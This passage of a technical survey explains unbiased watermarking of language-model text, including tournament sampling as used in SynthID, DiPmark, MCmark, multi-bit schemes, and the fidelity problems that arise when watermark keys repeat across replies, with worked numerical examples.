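A different limit applies to every unbiased reweighting function. Writing out the average divergence gives one term with ln qᵢ and another with ln pᵢ. In the second term, unbiasedness allows the average of qᵢ to be replaced with pᵢ, and the result is

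average divergence = H(P) − average of H(R_E(P)),

where H is the entropy. He and colleagues use this identity to prove that the strength of an unbiased watermark cannot exceed the entropy of the next-token distribution. It reaches that maximum only if every keyed distribution puts all its probability on one token, as Gumbel-delta does. Gamma falls short in the example because four of its six keyed distributions still have an entropy of 0.673 nats. Their contribution to the average is 0.449, and subtracting this from 1.030 again gives 0.58.

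The gap between the two methods depends on the distribution:

| Next-token probabilities | Gumbel-delta, in nats | Gamma, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.030 | 0.581 |
| Ten tokens with 0.1 each | 2.303 | 0.693 |

The methods are equally strong for a fair coin, where Gamma always makes one side certain. With ten equally likely tokens, Gamma rules out five, and the choice among the other five is still random. Gamma is also weak when one token is nearly certain. A token with probability 0.99 covers the midpoint in either order, so Gamma can change its probability only to 0.98 or 1. Gumbel-delta also has little signal there, but eight times as much as Gamma.

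The entropy limit does not apply to biased methods. The hard green list with one green token out of three has an average divergence of 1.17 nats, more than the example's entropy of 1.03 nats, but it reaches this divergence by choosing all three tokens equally often.

Total variation distance, the usual measure of fidelity, ranks the two unbiased methods in the same order. In the example, the keyed distribution's average distance from P is 0.62 for Gumbel-delta and 0.43 for Gamma.

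### How the departure becomes a signal

Someone without the key sees only the average over codes, which is P. The detector can recompute the code, so it can compare the token with the keyed distribution for that code. Suppose an ordinary draw from the model would give A half the time. The watermarked sampler never picks A at a position where Gamma's order is A, B, C, and always picks it where the order is C, B, A. Over many positions, A appears as often as it would under P, but the positions where it appears correlate with the codes.

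If the detector knows the model's probabilities, it can measure this match with the log-likelihood ratio

ln(R_E(P)(x) / P(x)),

where x is the token in the text. The ratio is positive if the key made the token more likely and negative if the key made it less likely. Hu and colleagues use the sum over all tokens as a watermark score, since a classic result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, says that no other test with the same false positive rate detects more watermarked text. For text from the keyed sampler, the expected value of the ratio for one code is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average divergence is therefore the score that the detector can expect to gain per token.

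He and colleagues also show how this affects the length of text that a detector needs. They measure evidence by the p-value, the probability that text written without the key would score at least as high. If D is the average divergence per token, the p-value after n tokens shrinks roughly as e^(−nD) in long texts. At the example's three probabilities, Gumbel-delta would reach a p-value of about 3 in 100,000 after ten tokens, and Gamma after eighteen. These figures are rough, because the theorem describes what happens as texts grow long. Gumbel-delta has this rate because an ordinary draw would have to match the keyed choice at every position to pass as watermarked, and the chance of this is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

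For an unbiased watermark, the average divergence also equals the mutual information between the token and the code, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The mutual information is zero if the token and the code are independent, as they are when a person writes the text without the key.

These rates describe an ideal detector that knows the next-token distribution at every position, but a real detector usually doesn't have the prompt. He and colleagues therefore distinguish a watermark's strength from how well a practical detector performs, and note that detector performance can differ between two watermarks of similar strength. For example, delta-reweighting by inverse transform is exactly as strong as Gumbel-delta because both put all the probability on one token, but it is harder to detect without the model's probabilities.

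Unbiasedness also helps protect people who write without the key. For any fixed token x that the model could have written, R_E(P)(x) averages to P(x) over all codes, so the plain ratio R_E(P)(x)/P(x) averages to 1. In the table for Gamma, the ratio for B is 2 in three orders and 0 in the other three. Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization*, use this property to find watermarked passages within longer documents. They treat the ratio as an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no watermark, and multiply the e-values of the tokens they check in each passage.

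The same ratio would be unsafe with the green-list boost. In the three-token example with δ = 2, it averages 0.85 for A and 1.28 for C, so text by a person who happened to choose unlikely words would accumulate evidence of a watermark that was not there. The usual green-list detector avoids this by counting green tokens, since a token's chance of being green does not depend on the probability the model gave it.

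## Tournament sampling and other variants

Gumbel-delta reweighting puts all the probability on one token in a single step. Tournament sampling, which Google's SynthID-Text uses, moves towards the same outcome in many small steps, each with its own keyed numbers. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, describes it as a knockout competition between candidate tokens.

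### How the tournament works

To write one token with a tournament of m rounds, the software does the following:

1. It hashes the key and the last few tokens (four in Google's experiments) into a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a keyed value for every token in every round. The values are usually 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. It draws 2^m candidates from the next-token distribution with ordinary randomness. The same token can appear many times.
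4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round value advances, and a fair coin breaks ties.
5. It pairs the winners again and compares their second-round values, and so on until one token is left.

A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Google's experiments mostly used thirty rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates per token. The software can instead calculate each token's probability of winning and draw once from that distribution. On Google's Gemma 7B model, thirty rounds added 0.57% to the time per token.

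### One round

Suppose a match has two candidates, both drawn from the next-token distribution, and let q be the total probability of the tokens whose keyed value is 1. A token x with value 1 beats every token with value 0. One of the two candidates is x and the other has value 0 with probability 2p(x)(1 − q). If the other candidate also has value 1, the coin decides, which adds p(x)q. The total is p(x)(2 − q). A token with value 0 can win only by a coin toss against another token with value 0, so its total is p(x)(1 − q). A single formula covers both cases, as in Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*:

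new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − q),

where g(x) is the keyed value of x. For the running example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are eight possible sets of keyed values:

| Keyed values of A, B, C | q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
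| 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The round is unbiased because g(x) and q both average one half, so the factor in brackets averages 1. The new probabilities already add up to 1, so there is no need to divide by a new total, as there is with the green-list boost.

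*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) derives the same formula from an optimisation problem. The round's output is the distribution that maximises the expected keyed value minus a penalty for departing from the input. The penalty is half the chi-squared distance, which sums the squared differences in probability, each divided by the original probability. Using a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead gives the green-list boost.

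For further rounds, the software applies the formula again to the previous round's output, with new keyed values. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that this gives exactly the tournament's distribution. The two finalists come from separate halves of the draw, so for given keyed values they are independent samples from the distribution that the earlier rounds produce. The whole tournament is also unbiased, because averaging over the last round's values gives back the distribution before that round, and the same is true of each earlier round.

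### Why each match has two candidates

A two-candidate match is unbiased when averaged over keys. If the candidates are different tokens, each is equally likely to have the higher keyed value, so the match picks one of two ordinary draws at random, and the result is itself an ordinary draw.

This fails with three candidates because copies of a token share one keyed value. Suppose the candidates are A, A and B. An unbiased rule would pick A two times in three. With the shared value, A scores higher than B a quarter of the time, B scores higher a quarter of the time, and they tie half the time, in which case A wins two times in three. A therefore wins with probability 7/12, or about 0.583. The second copy of A helps only in a tie, so frequent tokens lose some of their advantage.

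Wang and colleagues also give the formula for a match with N candidates. If z is the total probability of the tokens with value 0, a token x wins with probability p(x)z^(N−1) if its value is 0 and p(x)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z) if its value is 1. With three candidates, the average probabilities of A, B and C are 0.485, 0.306 and 0.209. As N grows, the probability that a token with value 0 wins approaches 0 unless every token has value 0, so the match approaches a hard green list. The averages then approach 0.417, 0.322 and 0.261.

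Dathathri and colleagues offer matches with more than two candidates as a separate, "distortionary" setting for providers who will accept some loss of quality for a stronger watermark. The version they put into Gemini uses two candidates per match.

### How much each round contributes

The detector recomputes the keyed values of each token in the text and averages them over all tokens and rounds. It does not need the model or the prompt. Text written without the key averages 0.5. For watermarked text, the one-round formula gives an expected first-round value of

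3/4 − (1/4) Σᵢ pᵢ².

The sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same token. It is 0.38 in the example, so the written token has a first-round value of 1 with probability 0.655. If one token is certain, the expected value falls to 0.5.

Each round makes the distribution more concentrated, leaving less randomness for the next round to use. A theorem in the *Nature* paper's supplement, which Feng and colleagues restate, gives the expected collision probability after a round. In the example, this probability rises from 0.38 to 0.43, and the expected keyed value in the second round falls to 0.642. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also propose a score that weights the rounds unequally.

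In the example, the keyed distribution after a single tournament round diverges from the original by only 0.083 nats on average, compared with 0.58 nats for Gamma reweighting. More rounds raise the total towards Gumbel-delta's 1.03 nats but cannot exceed it. Dathathri and colleagues nevertheless measured better detection with tournament sampling than with Gumbel-delta, especially at low entropy. Their result is compatible with the theoretical limit because the limit assumes a detector that knows the model's probabilities.

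Unlike Gumbel-delta, the tournament leaves some randomness even when the key is fixed. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes a version whose keyed values are uniform between 0 and 1. With the values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50 from the earlier example, Gumbel-delta always picks B, while one round of this version gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24. But little of this randomness remains after thirty rounds. If two tokens start with equal probability and the keyed values are 0 or 1, the collision theorem implies that two draws with the same keyed values will differ at most about one time in ten.

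A provider can also divide the rounds between two keys. Feng and colleagues use a context window of one preceding token for some rounds and the whole preceding text for the others. An edit disrupts the short-window signal only nearby but destroys the long-window signal from that point on, so a text with only the short-window signal has probably been altered. In one example, they reversed the sentiment of a 200-token passage by changing nine words. The short-window score fell from 11.3 to 10.6 standard deviations above chance, while the long-window score fell from 9.6 to −0.8.

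### DiPmark

DiPmark, by Wu and colleagues, replaces Gamma reweighting's fixed cut at one half with an adjustable parameter α between 0 and 1/2. After the same keyed shuffle, it discards the first α of the line of probabilities, leaves the middle unchanged and doubles the last α.

If F(i) is the total probability of the first i tokens in the order, the new total is

max(F(i) − α, 0) + max(F(i) − (1 − α), 0).

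Setting α to 1/2 gives Gamma reweighting, and setting it to 0 leaves the distribution unchanged. With α = 0.2 and the order A, B, C, token A falls from 0.5 to 0.3, B stays at 0.3 and C rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the reverse order, A rises to 0.7, B stays at 0.3 and C drops to 0. The two results average to the original probabilities.

As with Gamma, pairing each order with its reverse shows that DiPmark is unbiased for every α. A smaller α keeps each keyed distribution closer to the original but weakens the signal. At α = 0.2, the average divergence in the example is 0.17 nats. For a single token, lowering α doesn't improve fidelity for a user without the key, because the keyed distributions already average to the original. It helps only when the same noise recurs and the user can see the effect of one particular code.

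DiPmark also has a detector that doesn't need the model. It reconstructs each shuffle and counts how many tokens come from the later part of the order, which the reweighting favours. The same count works for Gamma reweighting, whose original log-likelihood score requires the model's probabilities.

### MCmark

MCmark, from *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, divides the vocabulary into segments and uses the key to choose one to favour. The detector checks how often tokens fall in the chosen segment. With l segments of equal size, about one in l tokens should fall there in text written without the key.

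To favour a segment without bias, the software can multiply the chosen segment's probability by l, capped at 1. Any remaining probability goes to the segments that originally had more than 1/l, in proportion to their excess. Tokens within each segment keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose A, B and C are each a segment of their own. The table shows the result for each choice:

| Chosen segment | A | B | C |
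|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The unbiased rule outputs the chosen token 83% of the time, whereas a hard green list would always output it. When B or C is chosen, the rule sometimes outputs A instead, to compensate for A's probability being above one third. A fixed key therefore does not always determine the output, as the second and third rows show. The detector needs only each token's segment, so it works without the model.

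### GumbelSoft

The plain Gumbel-max sampler gives identical answers to a repeated question. *GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) varies them by changing the last step. It still adds keyed Gumbel noise to each logit, but then divides the sums by a second temperature τ, applies the softmax and draws a token with ordinary randomness. As τ approaches 0, this becomes the original rule of taking the token with the largest sum.

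The detector adds up the Gumbel noise of the tokens in the text. In text written without the key, the noise averages 0.577 per token. Under the original rule, a chosen token with probability p has an average noise of 0.577 − ln p, because the highest sum of ln p and noise has a mean of 0.577 whichever token is chosen. GumbelSoft keeps most of this signal because, when it doesn't choose the token with the highest sum, it tends to choose one with a sum almost as high, whose noise is often high too.

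Fu and colleagues tested this on a small chat model by asking it twenty questions fifty times each. They measured the overlap between answers with self-BLEU, which is 1 when the answers are identical. At τ = 0.3, self-BLEU fell from 1 to 0.745. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. It was 0.911, almost the same as the original rule's 0.908. Drawing 20% of tokens without the key gave a similar self-BLEU of 0.762 but reduced the AUROC to 0.867.

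The cost is that GumbelSoft is no longer unbiased. Fu and colleagues do not analyse its distribution fully, but the Gumbel-max trick itself shows what happens. Drawing from a softmax with temperature τ is the same as adding fresh Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, and taking the largest sum. GumbelSoft therefore selects the token with the largest value of

ln pᵢ + Gᵢ + τG′ᵢ,

where G is keyed and G′ is fresh. The combined noise is more spread out than a standard Gumbel variable, so it acts much like a slightly higher temperature. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the likelier token's average probability falls to about 0.89. This is a small change, but it occurs at every uncertain position.

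### Permute-and-flip

Permute-and-flip changes the distribution on purpose. Zhao, Li and Wang (2024), in *Permute-and-Flip*, adapted it from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish results without revealing too much about individuals. Without a watermark, it works as follows:

1. The software shuffles the vocabulary at random.
2. It takes the first token and accepts it with a probability of pᵢ divided by the highest probability of any token.
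3. If it rejects the token, it moves on to the next one, and it stops at the first acceptance.

The software always accepts the most likely token if it reaches that token, so the procedure cannot run out of tokens without accepting one. If rejected tokens went back into the pool, the result would be an ordinary draw from the softmax. Leaving them out favours the most likely token. In the running example, A, B and C have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and their final probabilities are 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16. The total variation distance from the original distribution is 0.08.

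Zhao and colleagues justify this change by how the method responds to errors in the logits. If no logit changes by more than d, any token's log-probability changes by at most 2d/T, the same guarantee as for softmax sampling at temperature T. With that guarantee, permute-and-flip chooses poor tokens less often than softmax sampling, and in some cases it halves the average gap between the chosen logit and the highest one. Lowering the softmax temperature also makes unlikely tokens rarer, but it weakens the guarantee. For two tokens with softmax probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, permute-and-flip chooses the less likely one 5.6% of the time. Softmax sampling needs a temperature about 22% lower to match this.

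In 2021, Ding and colleagues showed that permute-and-flip is equivalent to adding exponential noise to each logit divided by T and picking the token with the largest sum. The keyed version uses this result by computing the noise as −ln rᵢ, where rᵢ is the token's keyed value. Low keyed values now favor a token instead of high ones. With the values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50, permute-and-flip picks A instead of B. The detector adds up −ln r over the text, which averages 1 per token in text written without the key.

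This watermark is unbiased relative to permute-and-flip sampling, whose next-token distribution it preserves exactly, but not relative to softmax sampling.

### Carrying a message

The methods described so far can only detect whether a text has a watermark. Some newer methods also encode a message, such as a user number or a model version, by using it to select the noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every possible message, an unbiased sampler stays unbiased.

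*MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) encodes a bit by transforming the keyed values. To send a 1, the software uses each value u as it is, and to send a 0 it uses 1 − u. Both are uniform between 0 and 1. In the running example, the values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50 make the Gumbel-max rule write B. Their mirror images, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.50, make it write A. When a detector finds B, it computes a value of 0.70 if it assumes the bit was 1 and 0.30 if it assumes 0, so evidence for one bit also counts against the other. In an analysis of two-token choices, Jiang and colleagues show that this kind of mirroring doubles the average score gap between the right and the wrong bit, compared with using an independent key for each.

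For a symbol M of m bits, the software replaces u with (M/2^m − u) mod 1, where "mod 1" means subtracting the value rounded down to a whole number. This spaces the symbols evenly and keeps the values uniform. The same idea works for tournament sampling and for methods like Gamma reweighting, where the software mirrors each token's place in the shuffled order.

A longer message needs a rule for deciding which token carries which symbol. MirrorMark assigns each token to the symbol that has had the fewest so far, breaking ties with the key and the context. It resets the counts when a hash of recent tokens matches a set pattern or after a maximum number of tokens, so an inserted or deleted word disrupts the count only for a limited stretch.

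*CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) instead feeds part of the message into the pseudorandom function. It splits the message into chunks, and at each position the key and the context window determine which chunk to use. It computes the keyed values from the key, the window, the chunk's content and the candidate token, then applies the Gumbel-max rule. When a window recurs within a reply, CertMark uses the position number in place of the message so that the noise is always new.

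The decoder reads a chunk by recomputing the keyed values of the written tokens for every possible content and keeping the content with the highest score. Splitting the message makes this practical, since a 16-bit message in four chunks requires 64 trials instead of 65,536.

The decoder also limits the chance of returning a wrong message. For wrong content, the keyed values are independent of the text, so Batorski and colleagues can calculate the exact distribution of the score. If a wrong content would reach a four-bit chunk's best score by chance once in 100,000 trials, the chance that any of the fifteen wrong contents reaches it is at most 15 in 100,000. The decoder returns nothing if this bound exceeds a chosen limit. It needs only the text and the key, but an optional second decoder also uses the model's probabilities and recovers messages more accurately. For a fixed key and message,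 CertMark still gives the same reply to the same prompt. The paper proposes adding a fresh random number to each reply but does not test this.

Carrying more bits can distort the distribution. Wang and colleagues' method, WorldCup, runs a tournament with the ordinary keyed values to send a 0 and swaps the zeros and ones in those values to send a 1. To put two bits into each token, it adds and subtracts several tournament distributions, which produces a biased distribution. In one test with 16-bit messages, the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it, rose from 7.9 with one bit per token to 12.9 with two.

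The table compares the variants, with Gumbel-delta and Gamma for reference. A method is deterministic here if the same key, context window, next-token distribution and message always give the same token.

| Method | Unbiased | Deterministic for a fixed key | Detection needs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-delta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gamma | Yes | No | Only for the log-likelihood score |
| Tournament, two candidates per match | Yes | No, but nearly so after many rounds | No |
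| Tournament, three or more per match | No | No | No |
| DiPmark | Yes | No | No |
| MCmark | Yes | No | No |
| GumbelSoft | No | No | No |
| Permute-and-flip | Only relative to its own distribution | Yes | No |
| MirrorMark | Yes, if the underlying sampler is | Depends on the underlying sampler | No |
| CertMark | Yes | Yes | No, but the model improves recovery |

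## When keys repeat

The guarantees so far cover a single token, drawn with noise the software has not used before. But a reply can run to hundreds of tokens, and a user can ask the same question twice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate three levels of fidelity in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. The table adds a fourth standard from cryptography.

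| Standard | What has to match the unwatermarked model | What is enough to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Token fidelity | One token, averaged over keys | An unbiased reweighting function |
| Reply fidelity | One whole reply, averaged over keys | Also, new noise at every position in the reply |
| Multi-reply fidelity | Several replies taken together, averaged over keys | Also, new noise at every position in all the replies |
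| Undetectability | Everything an efficient test can measure, with any prompts | A secure pseudorandom function, and repeats too rare to find |

Hu and colleagues give multi-reply fidelity a formal definition, which they call n-shot undetectability. Let P be the model without a watermark and P_k the model with key k. For a prompt a and any n replies x¹ to xⁿ, the definition requires

P(x¹ | a) × … × P(xⁿ | a) = average over k of [P_k(x¹ | a) × … × P_k(xⁿ | a)].

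With n = 1, this is reply fidelity. With larger n, the average comes after the multiplication, because the provider uses the same key for all n replies.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a service that returns a random bit. The watermarked version uses a random bit as its key and always returns that key. A single request is equally likely to return 0 or 1, just as it is without the watermark. But two requests return 00 or 11, each half the time, whereas the unwatermarked service returns all four pairs equally often. The total variation distance between the two services' outputs is 0 for one request, 0.5 for two and 0.998 for ten. The same problem arises within a single text if every position uses the same code. A string of random bits is then all zeros or all ones, even though each bit is fair when averaged over keys.

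In the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two ordinary draws give the same token 38% of the time. Two draws with the same code always agree under Gumbel-delta reweighting and agree 68% of the time under Gamma.

### Where repeated noise comes from

Short context windows cause repeats within a reply. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this by asking Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, for lists, such as twenty titles for a paper on watermarking. They computed the Gumbel-max noise from the preceding token alone. The model put the same comma or line break between items, so the noise after each separator was identical and the lists degenerated into repetition. A window of four tokens helped a great deal, but some text was still noticeably repetitive. With a window that long, a user can evade detection by replacing about 20% of the tokens.

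Replies to the same prompt all start with the same window, and different prompts can share a window too. In Hu and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the window covered only the summary written so far, so every summary started with the same window, whatever the document.

A window of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10²⁰ values, but real text uses a few of them over and over, so windows repeat long before all the possible values have appeared.

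### Skipping windows already seen

Hu and colleagues solve this by having the software record each window it uses. If the current window is new, the software applies the reweighting function. If it is already recorded, the software draws the token from the next-token distribution with ordinary randomness. Each code then affects at most one token. Codes for different windows are independent, so the scheme meets the definition for every n, provided the record covers all n replies.

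Without this memory, a user can construct a prompt that exposes the watermark. Hu and colleagues suggest asking for random binary digits separated by five dots. Their window is five tokens long, so if each dot is a token, the dots fill the window and every digit after them has the same code. Gumbel-delta would then produce the same digit each time. With the memory, only the first digit after the dots is keyed. Hu and colleagues note that Aaronson did not mention such a memory in his lecture.

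The drawbacks of the memory depend on how long it is kept. Clearing it after each reply secures only reply fidelity. Hu and colleagues cleared it before each batch, which protects the replies within a batch but not across batches. Protecting all users would take one memory shared by every server, and it would grow with almost every token. Common phrases would also lose their watermark, because only the first reply to use a window carries a signal at that position. The detector can ignore repeats within the text it is testing, but without the shared memory it has no record of which windows earlier replies had used.

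### A long list of keys

Instead of context windows, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a list of n entries, each holding the noise for one position, which the provider and the detector share. For each reply, the software starts at a random entry and uses the entries in order, returning to the top after the last one. A reply of up to n tokens never uses an entry twice, so it has exact reply fidelity.

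The detector is not given the starting place in the list, and the user may have cut or edited the text. It therefore compares blocks of the text with every stretch of the list and keeps the best match, allowing for inserted and deleted tokens. To get a p-value, it repeats the search with freshly drawn lists and checks how often they match the text at least as well as the real one does. Because the noise does not depend on neighbouring tokens, replacing a token affects the match only at that position.

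Multi-reply fidelity requires a much longer list. If the list has n entries, two replies of m tokens use overlapping entries with probability of about 2m/n. T replies form about T²/2 pairs, so the expected number of overlaps is roughly mT²/n, and n must be much larger than mT² to make any overlap unlikely. For ten replies of 100 tokens, mT² is 10,000. With a list of 10,000 entries, one comparison on a laptop took 3.21 seconds for the most robust version of the method and 0.004 seconds for the fastest. For a million replies of 100 tokens, mT² is 10¹⁴. Since the time grows in proportion to the list, the most robust version would take about a thousand years per text with a list of that length.

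Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend short lists and report that 256 entries did not noticeably affect quality. But their samplers are deterministic once the starting point is fixed, so 256 entries allow at most 256 different replies to a prompt. A user who keeps sending the same prompt would see a repeat after about twenty requests on average. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) replaces the list with an automaton, a network of states that the software moves through at random, which allows far more distinct replies.

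### Seeds that wait for entropy

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, seed the noise from the text, but only once the text has become unpredictable enough. The software draws the opening tokens with ordinary randomness and adds up −ln p for each token it writes. When the total passes a threshold, those tokens form a block, and the block and the key together seed the noise for the next block. Each later block seeds the one after it in the same way.

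The threshold controls how often seeds repeat. A block with a total of 20 nats had a probability of e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, so another reply to the same prompt is very unlikely to reproduce it. Christ and colleagues prove that without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the previous replies. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Their standard is looser than n-shot undetectability in that it allows differences too small for any feasible computation to find, but stricter in that it covers any mixture of prompts.

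Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that for m replies of T tokens each, a typical block needs at least ln(mT)/h tokens, where h is the average entropy per token. Alpaca-7B's replies had about 0.70 nats per token, so ten replies of 100 tokens would need blocks of about ten tokens, and a million would need about 26. Block length therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of replies, whereas a key list has to grow with the square of that number.

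The scheme is easy to disrupt, however. Changing one token in a block prevents the detector from recomputing the noise for the next block, so with blocks of ten tokens, replacing about a tenth of the text can remove the watermark. A short or predictable reply may end before its first block is complete and carry no watermark. Christ and colleagues did not test the scheme experimentally.

### Why a repeated key has to distort

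Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that a watermark breaks multi-reply fidelity if it uses a key more than once. Suppose two replies, each one token long, use the same key k, and let q_k be the probability that the keyed distribution gives to some token x. Token fidelity requires the average of q_k over all keys to equal p, the token's original probability. The chance that both replies are x is the average of q_k², which multi-reply fidelity requires to equal p². But the average of q_k² is greater than p² unless q_k is the same for every key. So q_k must always equal p, which means there is no watermark.

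The excess is the variance of q_k across keys. For token A in the running example, p² is 0.25, while the average of q_k² is 0.42 under Gamma and 0.5 under Gumbel-delta.

This argument is sound and consistent with Hu and colleagues' guarantee. Skipping a window the second time it appears removes the signal at exactly the positions where the proof rules out an unbiased one.

The weaker part of the paper is its claim that repeats are inevitable. Wu, Chen and colleagues consider giving each reply its own secret key, but object that the detector would then have to try them all. If each of M keys has a false positive rate of p₀, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p₀)^M, which approaches 1 as M grows. With 1,000 keys and a p₀ of 3 in 100,000, it is about 3%. But this calculation keeps the threshold fixed. Restoring the original rate takes a stricter threshold, which requires ln 1,000,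 or about 6.9, extra nats of evidence. For an ideal detector of Gumbel-delta in the running example, that is about seven more tokens. The main limit on the number of keys is the time it takes to try them.

They also omit the preceding block of text from their description of Christ and colleagues' seed. That block makes repeats rare, whereas the secret key and the token's position alone would soon repeat. Wu, Chen and colleagues concede that an unlimited supply of keys could make fidelity across multiple replies possible.

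*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a related proof and introduces a benchmark called UWBench. The proof fixes the key and treats the replies to one prompt as independent draws from the distribution for that key. If this distribution differs at all from the model's, enough replies will reveal the difference. For example, Gamma with the order A, B, C never writes A, whereas ten ordinary draws would all miss A only about one time in a thousand.

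Wu, Cui and colleagues state the result for every detectable watermark, but their proof does not cover a scheme that keeps a record of its windows, because that scheme's replies are not independent. The proof also sets no limit on the number of replies. It applies to Christ and colleagues' scheme, but would require far more replies than anyone could collect.

### The beta-watermark

A repeated key must distort the distribution, so Wu, Chen and colleagues try to reduce the distortion. Their beta-watermark starts from the same shuffled line as Gamma. Gamma discards the left half, but the beta-watermark rescales it to a total of β and the right half to a total of 1 − β. Setting β to 0 gives Gamma, and setting it to 0.5 leaves the distribution unchanged.

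With β = 0.2 and the order A, B, C, the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The reverse order gives 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. Averaging the two sets gives the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two draws with the same code agree 49% of the time, compared with 68% for Gamma and 38% for ordinary sampling.

The detector works like DiPmark's, except that a token's score rises gradually with its place in the order. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.7% of texts with β = 0, 71.1% with β = 0.2 and 40.7% with β = 0.3.

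### Measured drift over many replies

Both teams measured how far repeated replies drift from the original model. For each prompt, they averaged a quality score over many watermarked replies with the same key and over equally many unwatermarked ones. They took the absolute difference between the two averages, then averaged it over the prompts. The baseline is the difference between two unwatermarked sets, which arises by chance.

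Wu, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each, and UWBench used ten prompts with 1,000 replies each. The table shows the drift in summary perplexity and in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

| Method | Perplexity, 2024 study | BLEU, 2024 study | Perplexity, UWBench | BLEU, UWBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
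| Beta-watermark, β = 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Gamma | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| Tournament sampling | – | – | 0.83 | 2.53 |
| Gumbel-delta, context window | 1.89 | 5.64 | – | – |
| Gumbel-delta, key list | – | – | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2.08 | 3.78 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

In the 2024 study, Gumbel-delta's drift is six to seven times the baseline, which is about what one would expect if all 100 replies to a prompt were identical. Their average would then be a single draw, which varies far more than an average of 100, and the expected ratio to the baseline would be √(101/2), or 7.1. The drift therefore reflects a loss of variety and does not mean that the replies are worse on average. The green list's perplexity drift is about as large, but it occurs because the boost systematically favours less probable text.

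UWBench's figures are less certain because they rest on only ten prompts. Gamma's perplexity drift was even below the baseline. Wu, Cui and colleagues also derive a threshold above which drift is statistically significant. It is about 0.06 for scores between 0 and 1, a 5% error rate and 10,000 replies. Only one of the drifts they report in two such scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-1, exceeds it once the baseline is subtracted. The threshold is very cautious because it has to hold for any bounded score.

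Random starting places in a key list of 256 entries should keep the drift below twice the baseline, but the measured drift is 11 times the baseline for perplexity and 20 times for BLEU. These ratios are closer to the 22 expected if all 1,000 replies were identical. The benchmark may therefore have used a fixed starting place, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did to make their own experiments reproducible.

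### Which kind of fidelity matters

Hu and colleagues argue that reply fidelity is enough to preserve quality, because downstream invariance requires nothing more. This invariance holds even if a user can discover the watermark by repeating a request. A provider uses only one key or a few, but a test with thousands of different questions also uses thousands of different codes, which has much the same effect as averaging over keys. The drift measurements do not contradict this, since Gumbel-delta can give the same reply every time a prompt is repeated and still have the right average quality across prompts.

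The average doesn't show what happens on any one question. Suppose a model answers a popular question correctly 70% of the time. With ordinary sampling, about 70% of the people who ask it get a correct answer. With a deterministic sampler and a fixed key, either all of them do or none do, although the chance of a correct answer is still 70% before the provider chooses the key. Reply fidelity is also not enough for a user who dislikes a reply and asks for another, a case that Wu, Chen and colleagues raise. Nor is it enough for anyone who draws several answers to pick the best or to estimate how often the model gives each one.

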